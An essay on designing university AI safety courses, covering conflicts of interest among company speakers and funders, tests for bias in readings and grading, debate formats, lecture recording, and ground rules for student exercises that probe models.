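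Harvard did spend a whole lecture on recursive self-improvement, and the notes, *cs 2881r week 6 recursive self improvement*, cover the question of when AI progress starts to accelerate itself. The four readings set in advance were mainly about how AI might speed up its own progress and where AI might be in 2030, while "The Case Against the Singularity" was listed as further reading. But a lecture on how fast self-improvement could go does not necessarily examine whether a company should attempt it. To answer the objection fully, the instructor could assign OpenAI's stated plan together with the best critique of it.

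### Company speakers and philanthropic funders

The same questions apply to anyone who speaks in a course or pays for one: what they stand to gain, whether they can influence the content, whether students know, and who gets to disagree.

Harvard's 2025 course page lists ten guests, of whom four worked at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind. Only two came from outside groups, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Company researchers can describe systems that outsiders never see, which is a good reason to invite them, but they may have to avoid subjects that would embarrass their employer.

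A guest's topic matters more than the number of company guests. OpenAI's chief economist gave the lecture on AI's economic effects, including job losses, although OpenAI sells tools that companies may use to replace workers. The two outside guests spoke about scheming and deception. In 2026, the economics lecture went to Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, who are known mainly for their academic work. They seem a better choice for this topic, though an instructor should also ask academics about consulting fees and shares.

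A philanthropic funder may want students to take a particular risk seriously, even though it does not profit from selling AI. Applicants for Open Philanthropy's course grants, for example, had to submit a reading list before the funder decided. An instructor who expects the funder to care about extinction may add a week on it without being asked. The hope of a second grant can have the same effect. The department can reduce both pressures by approving the reading list before anyone applies, publishing the grant terms and giving the funder no say over later changes. The instructor should tell students about the grant in the first class, just as they would disclose a job at OpenAI.

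Students cannot tell from a speaker's employer alone whether the speaker is likely to exaggerate the risk or play it down. The cynics in the Los Angeles Times article say large AI companies talk about danger because they want regulation that keeps out new competitors, but Coxon says executives express more fear in private than in public.

### What would count as evidence of bias

A high share of company speakers is weak evidence of biased selection. If 60% of suitable speakers worked at AI companies, an instructor who picked ten at random would still get eight or more from companies about 17% of the time. The same caution applies to readings. All five papers required before Harvard's lecture on training models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, but these companies are among the few organisations that train large models.

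To get better evidence of whether the course is biased, the department could ask two researchers who disagree about AI risk to each name, before term, the five most important objections to the course's main claims, then check whether the required readings cover them. If the readings cover eight of the ten, there is little reason to suspect bias. If they leave out all five from one researcher, the instructor needs a good explanation. An instructor also shows bias by dismissing an independent study for using only two models while accepting a company's study with the same weakness.

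Markers may also favour essays that reach a particular conclusion about AI risk. To test for this, the department could ask a lecturer from another course to write two equally well-argued essays, one concluding that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe and the other that it is unlikely to, and have the usual markers grade them without knowing who wrote them. A large gap between the grades would be worrying, although one pair of essays cannot prove much. A change in students' opinions would be an even weaker sign of bias, because good evidence should change people's minds.

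Harvard's course shows that a course can be balanced on one question and not on another. In its first reading, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a "normal technology" like electricity and reject both utopian and dystopian stories. The essay argues that AI will spread slowly wherever safety is critical, as Chooi, Siwek and Wang explain in their notes on the lecture. Students therefore read a serious challenge to forecasts of catastrophe in the first week. But one of them still complained that the course took "current industry work on AI safety as gospel", and criticism of catastrophe forecasts does little to test a company's claims about its own safety methods.

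This complaint appears several times in the evaluation, but the wording is nearly identical, so it probably comes from one student. Of the 29 who answered the question, 27 felt comfortable expressing their views on controversial topics. The complaint and this result could both be accurate, since the complaint was partly that the class had too little time for discussion.

### Formats that invite criticism

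Criticism is part of the assignment in the paper debates at Princeton University, which count for 35% of the grade. Each student joins two panels and can be the presenter only once, so everyone has to argue for or against a paper at least once. The presenter gets at most eight minutes, which leaves most of the time for argument. Defenders can answer the critics by pointing to a section that already deals with the problem or by describing an experiment that would address it. The rest of the class must write a few sentences beforehand about what they liked and disliked in the paper.

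An instructor could assign the sides at random. Students would then find it easier to criticise a paper by the instructor's employer, because nobody could assume that they were giving their own opinions. In a course at the University of Utah, Brown similarly has students rotate through roles when they discuss the week's papers.

Guest lectures can easily escape this kind of scrutiny. When Barak visited the Princeton course in March 2025, he presented deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that teaches a model written safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. Students could send him questions in advance through a form, but that day's scheduled debate was on another subject. Two students could have acted as critics of his paper for ten minutes, and a researcher who believes in the method should be able to answer them.

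Recording lectures may discourage controversial discussion, but it also lets outsiders check them for bias and people at other universities learn from them. Harvard published most of its lectures, and a student wrote that this was "one way to make sure discussions will never become too controversial". Guests could ask the staff not to record them, but the course page offered students no such option. A simple compromise is to record the lecture, then switch the camera off for the last 45 minutes. The room layout also matters, as the same student found it hard to see the rest of the class from Harvard's group tables.

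### Rules for exercises that probe models

Published syllabi say little about safeguards for these exercises. Harvard's course page suggests several experiments in which students look for weaknesses in models, including commercial ones, but it does not set out any rules for them. An instructor should write some before the first exercise:

- Students work only on models and accounts that the instructor has approved, and never on another organisation's live service without its written permission.
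- The goal is harmless, such as getting a model to reveal an invented password, so a successful attempt produces nothing dangerous.
- Students use invented personal data and keep their logs in a private folder.
- A student who finds a serious weakness stops, tells the instructor and does not post the details. The instructor reports it to the developer and decides with them what the student can publish.
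- Students can choose a different exercise if the material upsets them.

The fourth rule is particularly important in a course like Harvard's, which encouraged students to publish their work online. Students who want to publish should agree on a date with the instructor early, because a developer may need several weeks to fix a fault.
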